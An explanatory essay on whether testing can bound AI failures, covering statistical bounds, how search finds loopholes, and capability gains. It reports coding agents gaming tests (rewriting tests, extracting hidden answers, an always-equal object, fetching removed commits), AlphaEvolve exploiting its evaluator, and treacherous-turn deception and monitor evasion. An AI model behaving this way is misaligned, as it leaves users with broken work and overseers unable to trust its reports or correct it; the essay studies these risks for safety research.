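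They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The most common bugs appear first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

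The obstacle is less severe for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 1.32 years of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt would then shift to whether the simulation and the check for correct answers were trustworthy. The same doubt applies to coding agents. Developers can run them thousands of times, but METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of faults in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

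### Counting new behaviour instead of failures

The rule of three uses only the fact that a run was clean. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed a way to use more of the information from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for errors. It compared fuzzing to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. The ecologist's methods can then estimate the chance that the next input will do something no earlier input did.

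If the tool has found no errors so far, the first error will be a new behaviour. The chance that the next input reveals an error therefore can't exceed the chance that it reveals any new behaviour, which testers can estimate from the harmless new behaviours they have already seen. For independent random inputs, this limit is usually looser than the rule of three, because most campaigns have more than three behaviours seen only once. However, testers can also use the estimate to judge whether the program is still producing new behaviours, and roughly how much more testing they would need before these became rare. Developers could do the same with an AI agent by logging every distinct strategy it tried, including the legitimate ones, if they could reliably tell strategies apart.

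Böhme tried the estimators on six security-critical programs, which he fuzzed for a combined 8.2 months, and found reasonably low bias. His tool was adaptive, generating more inputs from those that had reached new code. This violates the assumption that every input comes from the same source, but the violation seemed to do little harm in that study.

However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when the tool is adaptive, because the tool's chance of finding a given error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimate fell below the permitted risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that risk. They proposed new estimators to correct for this, so there is some hope of estimating the risk well when testers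 know how the search works and can watch it.

The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program with one long, rarely used branch. After 99 runs, testers have seen four pieces of code exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The next run enters the branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces, so the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of the standard one's. An estimate based on a log of AI exploits could be too high for the same reason if one run led to a dozen related tricks and the team counted each as a separate discovery.

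### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so testers can estimate the probability of a bad answer before they have seen one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a specified bad answer. A query that the model has refused every time may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing that answer. Even if each query has only a one-in-100,000 chance, the probability of at least one bad answer across 100,000 queries is about 63%.

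Their method uses a test set to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. It converts each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line relating score to the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from, say, the worst query in 90,000. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape that makes this relationship a straight line.

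They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

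Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

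This is useful evidence that testers can forecast a failure before they have seen it. But they have to name the failure first to measure its probability. The method can therefore account for queries that nobody thought of, but only if they lead to a kind of harm that testers have already listed. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and they leave open how accurate the forecasts would be against adversaries who adapt.

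### How much change a bound can survive

All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones, and it is possible to work out how much resemblance a bound needs. Let $D$ describe how often each option comes up in testing and $D'$ how often it comes up in use, with $B$ again the set of loopholes. If no option is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$P_{D'}(B) \le k \, P_D(B).$$

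After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the bound on the right is 0.1% times $k$. If $k$ is 10, the bound on the failure rate in use is 1%, which may still be useful. If $k$ is 1,000, the bound is 100%, so the tests have ruled out nothing.

Optimization pressure can make $k$ enormous. In Yudkowsky's example of a program that misbehaves on one input in $10^{2300}$, an attacker who works out one bad input can submit it every time. A capability gain can be worse, because any action the system could not carry out during testing had probability zero under $D$, and no finite $k$ covers it. The same applies to a system that behaves differently when tested, as the digital organisms in Ofria's experiment did.

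A developer can bound the total rate of unlisted failures without naming any of them by running a fixed model on a steady supply of similar tasks and checking the results reliably. So the strongest reading of premise 1, that designers can't say anything quantitative about failures they haven't listed, is false. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. This is expensive but feasible for short tasks, and much less feasible for tasks that take an agent days.

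Irreversible failures are harder to bound, because nobody can collect 200 examples and count the kinds that appear once. Developers can test for them in simulation or look for less harmful behaviour that would precede them, but then the bound is only as good as the simulation or the choice of warning signs. No number of clean runs can establish that a system meets the worst-case standard. Sampling can show at most that loopholes are rare under the conditions tested. Whether that is enough depends on how large $k$ can become, which developers cannot determine from the old tests. They can keep $k$ small by restricting the tasks and tools to those they tested, but a new model may act differently even on the same tasks, so it is safest to restart the count of clean runs from zero.

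## How search finds the loopholes designers missed

A statistical bound on unlisted failures holds only while the cases a system meets in use resemble those it was tested on. According to premise 2, optimization pressure breaks this resemblance, because a hard search for high scores finds loopholes that random sampling would almost never find. The arithmetic behind the premise is sound, but its relevance to a particular AI system depends on whether something in that system searches for high scores and whether loopholes score better than honest work.

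### The nearest unblocked strategy

If designers catch an AI system doing something bad and add a penalty for it, Yudkowsky expects the system to do a slightly different version of the same thing. If the system rates option $X$ highest and the penalty covers $X$, its next-best option may be the one most like $X$ that avoids the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness.

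At first the AI organizes files and tells jokes. Its programmers give it more computing power, and it comes to understand the world well enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan and add a penalty for administering heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine. They penalize the other prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They then penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people. It plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take it. The programmers penalize that too, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and all seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates.

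The programmers in the story have the advantage of being able to read the AI's plans and change its goals until the last step. They still fail because each penalty covers only the behaviour they have just thought of.

According to Arbital, this pattern should appear only when three conditions all hold. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can satisfy the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designers to be sure they have described every relevant alternative. In tic-tac-toe, they could check the other eight squares and confirm that none works like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless series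 of patches.

Training a coding agent meets all three conditions. It strengthens whatever passes the tests, the agent's computer offers countless ways to obtain a file, and nobody has an exact definition of a good repair. When Poolside's engineers removed the later commits from the local history, the agent tried to download a fresh copy of the project. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, recounted something similar from its fleet-building competition. The rules required some ships to stay behind as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organizers made such swaps slower, but their new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

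Even an intelligent system may not infer from a penalty what its designers want to prevent. A child scolded for breaking a white vase knows not to break blue ones either, but Arbital argues that human concepts are more complicated than they look. The single word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules, and a few labelled examples would not be enough to identify it. A system that had already learned the concept from human writing would need far fewer examples. However, the concept would also have to shape the system's goals, because a system that accurately represents what its designers meant may still choose whatever scores highest.

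### The arithmetic of search

Suppose that one plan in a million is a loophole that scores higher than any honest plan. A system that picks a plan at random chooses a loophole once in a million times. If it instead draws $n$ plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it ends up with a loophole whenever there is at least one among the $n$. With $p$ as the share of plans that are loopholes, the chance of this is

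$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The chance is about 63% for the best of a million plans, where $np$ is 1, and 95% for the best of three million.

Suppose the designers find and block 90% of the loopholes, so that only one plan in ten million is still a loophole. The best of a million plans is then a loophole only 9.5% of the time, but searching ten million plans brings the chance back up to 63%. If the designers blocked 99.9%, the system would have to search a billion plans to reach the same 63%. Partial blocking therefore helps a lot if the size of the search is fixed, and much less if the search can grow.

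By the same reasoning, search weakens a bound from testing. Keeping the best of $n$ options makes any option at most $n$ times as likely as in a single draw, so $n$ replaces $k$, the factor by which use may differ from testing. The 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean single draws rises to 100% for the best of 1,000, which makes it useless.

Scott Garrabrant argues more generally in *Optimization Amplifies* that a strong search can make rare outcomes almost certain. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 rarely exceeds 4, but the largest of enough such numbers almost certainly does. A tiny change in the objective can also reverse the result of a strong search. Suppose a system draws numbers evenly from between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the result is usually near 0 or near 1, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 hardly changes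 this. With a very large number of draws, the first objective almost always selects a number near 1, and the second a number near 0. So an objective that is nearly right may be good enough for a weak search but disastrous for a strong one.

Garrabrant stresses that this applies to any optimization, adversarial or not. He wants researchers to aim for a deep formal understanding, like the one engineers have of steam engines, rather than certainty that an AI system will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

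The calculation depends heavily on loopholes outscoring honest plans. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand is honest and earns the same top score as the loopholes, and that the system breaks ties at random. Even an unlimited search then ends in a loophole only about one time in a thousand. But if only one plan in ten million is honest and earns the top score, ten of every eleven top-scoring plans are loopholes. Coding tests often produce such ties, because a real repair and a trick earn the same reward if both pass. We should therefore expect more cheating on tasks that an agent can barely do honestly, which fits the high cheating rates in ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution could pass.

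Real searches also differ from random draws. Digital evolution builds on candidates that have already scored well, so it may find a loophole much sooner than the formula suggests, or miss one if no similar candidates score well.

### When more search makes results worse

Developers use this kind of selection with language models. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a question, and a second model trained to score answers, called a reward model, picks one. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the quality of the chosen answer often rises with $n$ and then falls. Using several reward models together reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

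*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the pattern with a model that has three possible outputs. Two of them each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. Reward and quality are positively correlated across ordinary outputs, so the reward model looks useful, yet it gives the highest reward to the worst output. Applying best-of-$n$ selection gives the following results.

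| Outputs drawn | Chance of choosing the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it usually replaces the mediocre output with the good one. By 19 draws the gain is gone, and by 100 the results are much worse than with no selection. A developer who tested only up to four draws would conclude that more search was better.

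The turning point depends on the highest scores that good and bad answers can reach. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for scores that follow normal distributions. Suppose that correct answers have the higher average score, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but that the scores of wrong answers vary more, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. Correct answers win at first, but as $n$ grows the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

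$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is half a point larger, the crossover comes at about seven draws. If the standard deviation is only a quarter of a point larger, it comes at about 3,000. A developer could easily run tests below the crossover without knowing where it was. However, if correct answers have both a higher average score and more variation, further search keeps helping.

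Search need not end badly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality may change as optimization grows stronger: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, developers who can measure true quality can find the peak and stop there. Quantilizers use a similar idea, deliberately limiting how hard a system optimizes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-$n$ avoids the most severe form of this failure if extreme scores are not too common. The score of the chosen answer can then grow only slowly with $n$.

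### What the objective leaves out

Designers can also give a search the wrong target by omitting something they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, any such omission eventually leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes for the designers.

In their model, the world has $L$ features, and people are better off with more of each. A robot receives an objective that covers only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. Its objective gives it no reason to protect the omitted features, so it trades them away for any gain in the features the objective covers.

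Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. If the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, total utility is 16. An optimizer that counts only revenue and engagement may pass through an even split of 5 each, where the total reaches its maximum of 20, before continuing to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1. The designers would see several improvements before the overall decline.

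The loss in this example is modest because the optimizer gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. The theorem needs stronger assumptions to show that losses can be arbitrarily large. The objective must stay fixed and always increase with the features it covers, and the robot must push it to its limit. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The theorem also assumes compactness, which here means roughly that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the designers chose and whatever method the robot uses. The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens, so a real system might stop long before any harm occurred.

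Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a different result when people can watch the robot and replace its objective at regular intervals. At each step, people choose the features that currently yield the most benefit for the resources they use. Utility then improves as long as those features remain distinctly more valuable than the rest, provided the robot works slowly enough and never wastes resources. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a negligible gain. In that worst case, people can guarantee no better than zero benefit, which they get by switching the robot off immediately. Anyone who applies the worst-case standard without restricting what the system might do may therefore find that the only design certain to pass is one that does nothing.

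### Adversaries and samples

These calculations don't depend on the search having hostile intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research on reward hacking similarly: the gap between score and quality widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the score, whatever the optimizer intends. But intentions do affect how many loopholes the designers can safely leave. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguishes two situations that he admits he had been confusing until shortly before he wrote it.

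In one scenario, a model that already has bad aims looks for an action its overseers will miss. If ten smart people check its proposals, Shlegeris expects it to find something all ten overlook. Blocking some of its strategies makes little difference, because it needs only one that works.

In the other case, developers train one of a vast number of possible models. A few of these might pass every check during training and cause a catastrophe later. Training isn't aimed at finding these dangerous models, and one that is never trained can't do harm, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half the models that training might produce were aligned, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

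A filter that catches 90% of problems can be much more useful for screening trained models than for stopping a model that is searching for a way past it. Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a bad model, and that a test catches 90% of bad models without rejecting any good ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, only about 0.1% of those they keep are bad. But a model that is already searching for a way past a monitor with the same 90% catch rate can cancel out that protection by searching ten times as hard. Rewarding models for passing the test would also make it less useful, because training would then favour any model that passed, good or bad.

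Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom from AI at around 5% in 2023, bases his objection on this difference. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argues that training has no such attacker. Developers train models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. If a technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it, so Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

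Pope accepts that users craft inputs to make deployed models misbehave, and that a misaligned model would itself be an adversary. But he argues that the possibility of creating such a model later does not make current training adversarial, and he thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating one. He thinks building something that could withstand every hostile intelligence is probably impossible, and also unnecessary. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make even a very moral person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is misaligned. Pope instead asks whether a person or an AI avoids situations that would undermine its values.

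In the comments on his essay, Pope added that large language models had already brought enormous progress against specification gaming, because pretraining helps them generalize sensibly from limited instructions. A commenter agreed that gradient descent is neutral but said it still searches for a program that scores well, and that program may reason against its developers even though gradient descent does not. The commenter expected most combinations of score and training data to produce a misaligned AI, so developers would need a security mindset to choose a good one.

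By this point they are arguing about how common bad outcomes are, which the existence of a bad model can't settle. Pope is right that the worst-case standard does not follow from the fact that training is a search. But his 99% would still have to cover every powerful system anyone trains. Over 100 independent training runs, a 1% failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one bad model can do, which is the subject of premise 4.

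### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner accepts premise 2 for one family of designs and rejects it for another. Writing with Garrett Baker in 2022, he considered systems in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them, and the actor's main or only aim is a high score. Such an actor has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that would withstand this search, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds or petting dogs. He concludes that developers should not build AI this way.

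He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, she raises "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. In the other, she raises "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, which makes her rate any plan involving the teacher a little too highly. He starts to work less and spend more time near the teacher. When he is far smarter, he finds that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child never looks for the scribbles, because they would not help him work hard.

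Turner concludes that values don't have to be adversarially robust, because they steer a search and are not its target. He thinks of a value as a large collection of tendencies that influence decisions in particular situations. Someone who values candy may reach for it on sight, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate at the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value candy. But when an evaluation function is under maximum optimization pressure, one error in it may be enough to determine the result.

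An agent that can think about its own thinking should also avoid fooling itself. Suppose an AI wants to make diamonds and predicts that some line of thought would trick it into a plan that yields none. Its present values give it a reason not to pursue that line of thought. Turner concedes that such an agent will still make mistakes. If he compares three research projects while in a bad mood, he may reject the best one, but he doesn't expect the error to kill him. He is choosing among a few ordinary plans, so $n$ in the earlier calculation is small and severe loopholes are rare among the options.

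One critic answered that Turner had only hidden the conflict. A programmer who wants diamonds may end up with an AI that values something slightly different but regards it as diamonds. The programmer would see the AI exploiting a loophole, while the AI would see a clever way to make a great many diamonds. Turner's distinction explains why the AI would not try to deceive itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI and the programmer agree about what a diamond is.

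Another critic asked how developers would instil the right values. They would have to reward the AI for good behaviour during training, and their way of recognizing good behaviour may also have loopholes. If they wanted the AI to value diamonds, for example, it might hide a diamond from the evaluation system, or someone might accidentally use cubic zirconia, a lookalike, as a training example. Each wrong reward could shift the AI's values away from diamonds. Similarly, a mother who praises her son whenever he looks busy may teach him to value looking busy.

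Turner replies that rewards need to be right only for the situations that occur in training, and only until the AI is smart enough to steer its own development. This is far easier than scoring every plan an AI could imagine. He also says that the AI's values don't have to be perfect, and that an AI with the values of an ordinary decent person would do about as well as one with an idealized version of those values.

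That reply is strong when the agent never tries the loophole. But reinforcement learning involves a huge number of attempts, and training may reward any loophole that turns up among them. Thaman compared two closely related DeepSeek models and found that the one with much more reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts far more often, which suggests that such rewards have an effect. Premise 2 therefore still applies to the process that forms an agent's values, even if Turner is right about what the agent does once it has them. His view would be more reassuring if someone had shown how many wrong rewards those values can survive. A third critic asked how anyone could learn in advance that value formation tolerates such errors, and nobody yet has a good answer for highly capable systems.

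### Designs without an explicit target

Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital entry. He agreed that it would be hopeless to build an AI that maximizes some stated quantity and then rule out bad solutions with penalties, so he doubted that people would do this. Designers who want something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximize an explicitly defined goal. He read the nearest unblocked strategy as an argument against one kind of design, and expected reasonable researchers to work on others.

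Yudkowsky replied that their disagreement might come down to whether advanced AI systems will pursue consequences, or maximize anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would. Christiano had proposed an exception, "approval agents", which take the actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody designed them in more detail. Turner agrees on this point, since he classifies approval agents as systems that optimize a grader's output.

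Current practice counts partly against Christiano's forecast. Developers train coding agents toward an explicit target, passing tests, and the Qwen Team keeps patching that target by adding newly observed tricks to its list of forbidden patterns during training. But the finished agent may not have passing tests as its goal, because a training process can maximize a score without producing a model that tries to maximize it.

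### Which systems the premise fits

Premise 2 fits best when a program searches directly against a fixed score. A current example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that, on mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In some cases, the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. A function that was supposed to be positive everywhere could then pass the check and still be negative between those points. In other cases, the evaluator relied on the unreliable judgements of cheap language models. The researchers concluded that a carefully designed evaluator was critical to good results.

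The premise also applies to reinforcement learning, but only for loopholes the agent tries during training. It applies to a deployed agent if the agent plans towards a score, as evaluation-child does, or if its operator generates many candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It also applies when hostile users search for inputs that make the system fail. It fits poorly when a language model gives a single answer to an ordinary user and nothing selects among alternatives. The average-case failure rate is then a reasonable guide, provided the model has no hidden aim that would lead it to search for a way past its overseers.

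Agents that work unsupervised after extensive reinforcement learning are the hardest systems to classify. Some of their behaviour resembles evaluation-child's, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. But in ImpossibleBench, a stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks, which is hard to explain if only passing the tests drove its behaviour. Such agents seem to respond both to the score and to what people ask of them, and the balance may be different in the next model.

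## Capability gains and the limits of earlier tests

A natural precaution is to watch an AI system while it is weak and give it more power only if it behaves well. The philosopher John Danaher considered this a forceful objection to catastrophe scenarios, since rigorous tests in a constrained environment should reveal a dangerous system before anyone releases it. The reply, based on premises 3 and 4, is that a more capable system considers actions the tests never covered, and if one of them does irreversible harm, nobody can add it to the tests and try again.

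### The same objective with more options

Yudkowsky calls the problem a "context disaster". His Arbital article of that name describes an AI that does good while it is weak and harm once it is more capable, although it makes decisions the same way throughout. A statistical bound from the early tests doesn't cover the later system. The tests may still be informative if the two situations are alike, so Yudkowsky accepts that mathematics alone can't settle whether good behaviour will carry over.

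Suppose that $U$ is the AI's objective and $V$ is how good the outcome is for people, with $V = 0$ if nobody runs the AI at all. Let $\Pi_1$ be the options the AI can think of and carry out now, and $\Pi_2$ the wider set it has later. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the options that score highest on $U$ in each set, a context disaster occurs when

$$V(\pi_1^*) > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad V(\pi_2^*) < 0.$$

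Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximizes smiles. At first it can only make people smile by doing its work well. Later it could stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill the galaxies with microscopic smiling faces.

The inequality also applies to a coding agent whose objective is to pass the tests. Suppose the agent can only edit the program, and its best option is a careful repair that is good for users and has a 60% chance of passing. If the developers then let it edit the tests as well, it can rewrite them so that they pass 100% of the time. This is worse than having no agent, because users receive a broken program with a clean test report. The developers could have run the first version a million times without learning what the agent would do once it could edit the tests.

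Greater knowledge can widen the set of available loopholes as much as broader permissions can. For example, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any piece of text. Doing so required no access that a weaker model lacked, only thinking of the trick.

A wider set contains untested options almost by definition. Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that one of the new options will score highest and also do harm, and whether that is true depends on the agent's objective. If the agent also cared enough about telling its users the truth, the honest repair would score higher than rewriting the tests in both sets. Yudkowsky asks how shocked we should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if good behaviour in a weak AI failed to carry over to a strong one. He says people who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1. The inequality describes what they fear but doesn't show that they are right.

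### Three causes of a context disaster

Yudkowsky calls the cause in these examples "more options, more problems". The AI chooses whichever option scores highest, and as its set of options grows, the highest-scoring one gets worse for people. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone. If developers relied on patches, a larger set also contains more strategies that the patches don't block.

His second cause is a "treacherous turn", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The AI already knows that its aims differ from its programmers' aims and that they would change it if they found out, so it behaves as they hope until they can no longer stop it. In the notation above, the programmers expect $V$ to be positive during the early stage, while the AI already expects the long-run outcome to be negative.

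Yudkowsky illustrates why ordinary tests are weak evidence against this. Suppose that on Wednesday you will enter a deal in which an honest partner would give you a billion dollars and a con man could steal ten billion. On Tuesday you ask the partner for five-dollar bills, over and over, and he hands them over every time. An altruist would do that, but so would a con man. The evidence should change your mind only by the ratio

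$$\frac{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{deceptive})},$$

which is about 1 if the deceiver never slips.

However, passing many tests can quickly become strong evidence of honesty if a deceptive AI would sometimes slip up. If it gave itself away in one test in a thousand, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a clean record would multiply the odds of honesty by about 20. A treacherous turn defeats behavioural testing only if the AI becomes good at deception before anyone catches an earlier, clumsier attempt. Yudkowsky also allows for other kinds of evidence, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that would include its first intention to hide them.

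The third cause is "revving into the red", in which heavier computation drives some part of the system into unusual behaviour. In one of his examples, an AI considers simple explanations of the world more probable than complicated ones. It acts sensibly while it considers only ordinary explanations. With more computing power, it starts to consider universes so vast that the stakes grow far faster than the probabilities shrink, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects then dominate its decisions. This example is the least relevant of the three to systems like the coding agent, because it assumes an AI with an explicit formula for beliefs and decisions, which current language models don't have.

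### The omnipotence test

A system passes the Omni Test (in full, the omnipotence test) if it would stay safe with unlimited knowledge and power. A coding agent that cares only about passing tests fails the Omni Test, because with unlimited power it would make its tests pass regardless of what happened to the program or its users.

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks designers to avoid relying on guesses about an AI's limits, though they needn't expect it to be omnipotent. For example, programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in power and press a pause button are assuming they can react in time. Yudkowsky again proposes that the AI pause itself, this time at each new capability, until a programmer approves its use. He would also treat it as a bug if the AI ever searched for a way around a security measure, even if the search was certain to fail.

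He still sees a use for estimates of an AI's actual power. If designers have built an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, they can also put its hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. But he treats this as a second line of defence in case the first fails.

Christiano objected in a comment below the entry. He imagined an AI made of many subsystems, or a world with many AI systems, and asked whether the design had to stay safe if one of them became omniscient and the others did not. He said this kind of safety would be nice to have but was ambitious, and he didn't expect huge differences in power to arise unnoticed during normal operation. Whether designers should prepare for such differences therefore depended on which ones are plausible, an empirical question. He anticipated the reply that a system which fails at a large enough difference might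 fail at the real one, but he found it unconvincing when designers can say fairly precisely how much difference is safe.

Yudkowsky replied that if a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, its designers should build it to detect the gap and then limit A or shut down. He also asked what would keep such a system safe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

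The two positions are closer than they sound. Suppose a monitoring model checks the coding agent's work, and tests show the monitor is reliable as long as the agent is at most slightly more capable than the monitor. Christiano would want evidence that the gap will stay that small, and Yudkowsky would want an automatic stop if it doesn't. If the stop has few drawbacks, it is worth adding even for someone who doesn't think a large gap is likely. But the stop depends on measuring the gap, and designers can only measure the abilities they have thought of, so an agent could improve greatly at an unmeasured skill without triggering it. Pausing at every new capability avoids guessing how large a gap is safe, but a person or an automated system still has to recognize each new capability when it appears.

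### How smooth progress would have to be

Google DeepMind has based its safety plans on an answer to Christiano's empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. It concludes that the approach only has to work for systems that may plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable ones, and that anything beyond that can be left for later.

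They concede that a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if developers jumped in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. They can tolerate smaller surprises if three conditions hold: no model goes in a single step from failing at a task to doing it reliably, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each is confined to a narrow skill. The last condition matters because an AI that suddenly excels at one thing usually still lacks other skills it would need to do severe harm.

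Shah and colleagues have fairly good, though limited, evidence for the assumption. Large jumps are rare in the history of technologies that many people were working to improve. Researchers in one study could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Sudden gains do occur on single tasks, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in the literature in which a model went from chance to over 90% accuracy. In one, GPT-3 reached that level on a set of mathematical word problems after more than a tenfold increase in training computation.

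Shah and colleagues also explain that the assumption could fail if someone outside the company discovers a new way of prompting or equipping a model already in use. Users everywhere would then gain abilities that had never been tested for safety. The assumption also doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, years of progress could fit into a few months, and Shah and colleagues expect that safety work would then need AI assistance to keep up.

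*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap between the capability of AI and the capability of its controls as $G = C_{\text{AI}} - C_{\text{control}}$. If AI improves faster than its controls, the gap widens, even if progress is slow and there is no sudden jump. But a widening gap may still be small, and the formula does not imply that it will ever become dangerously large.

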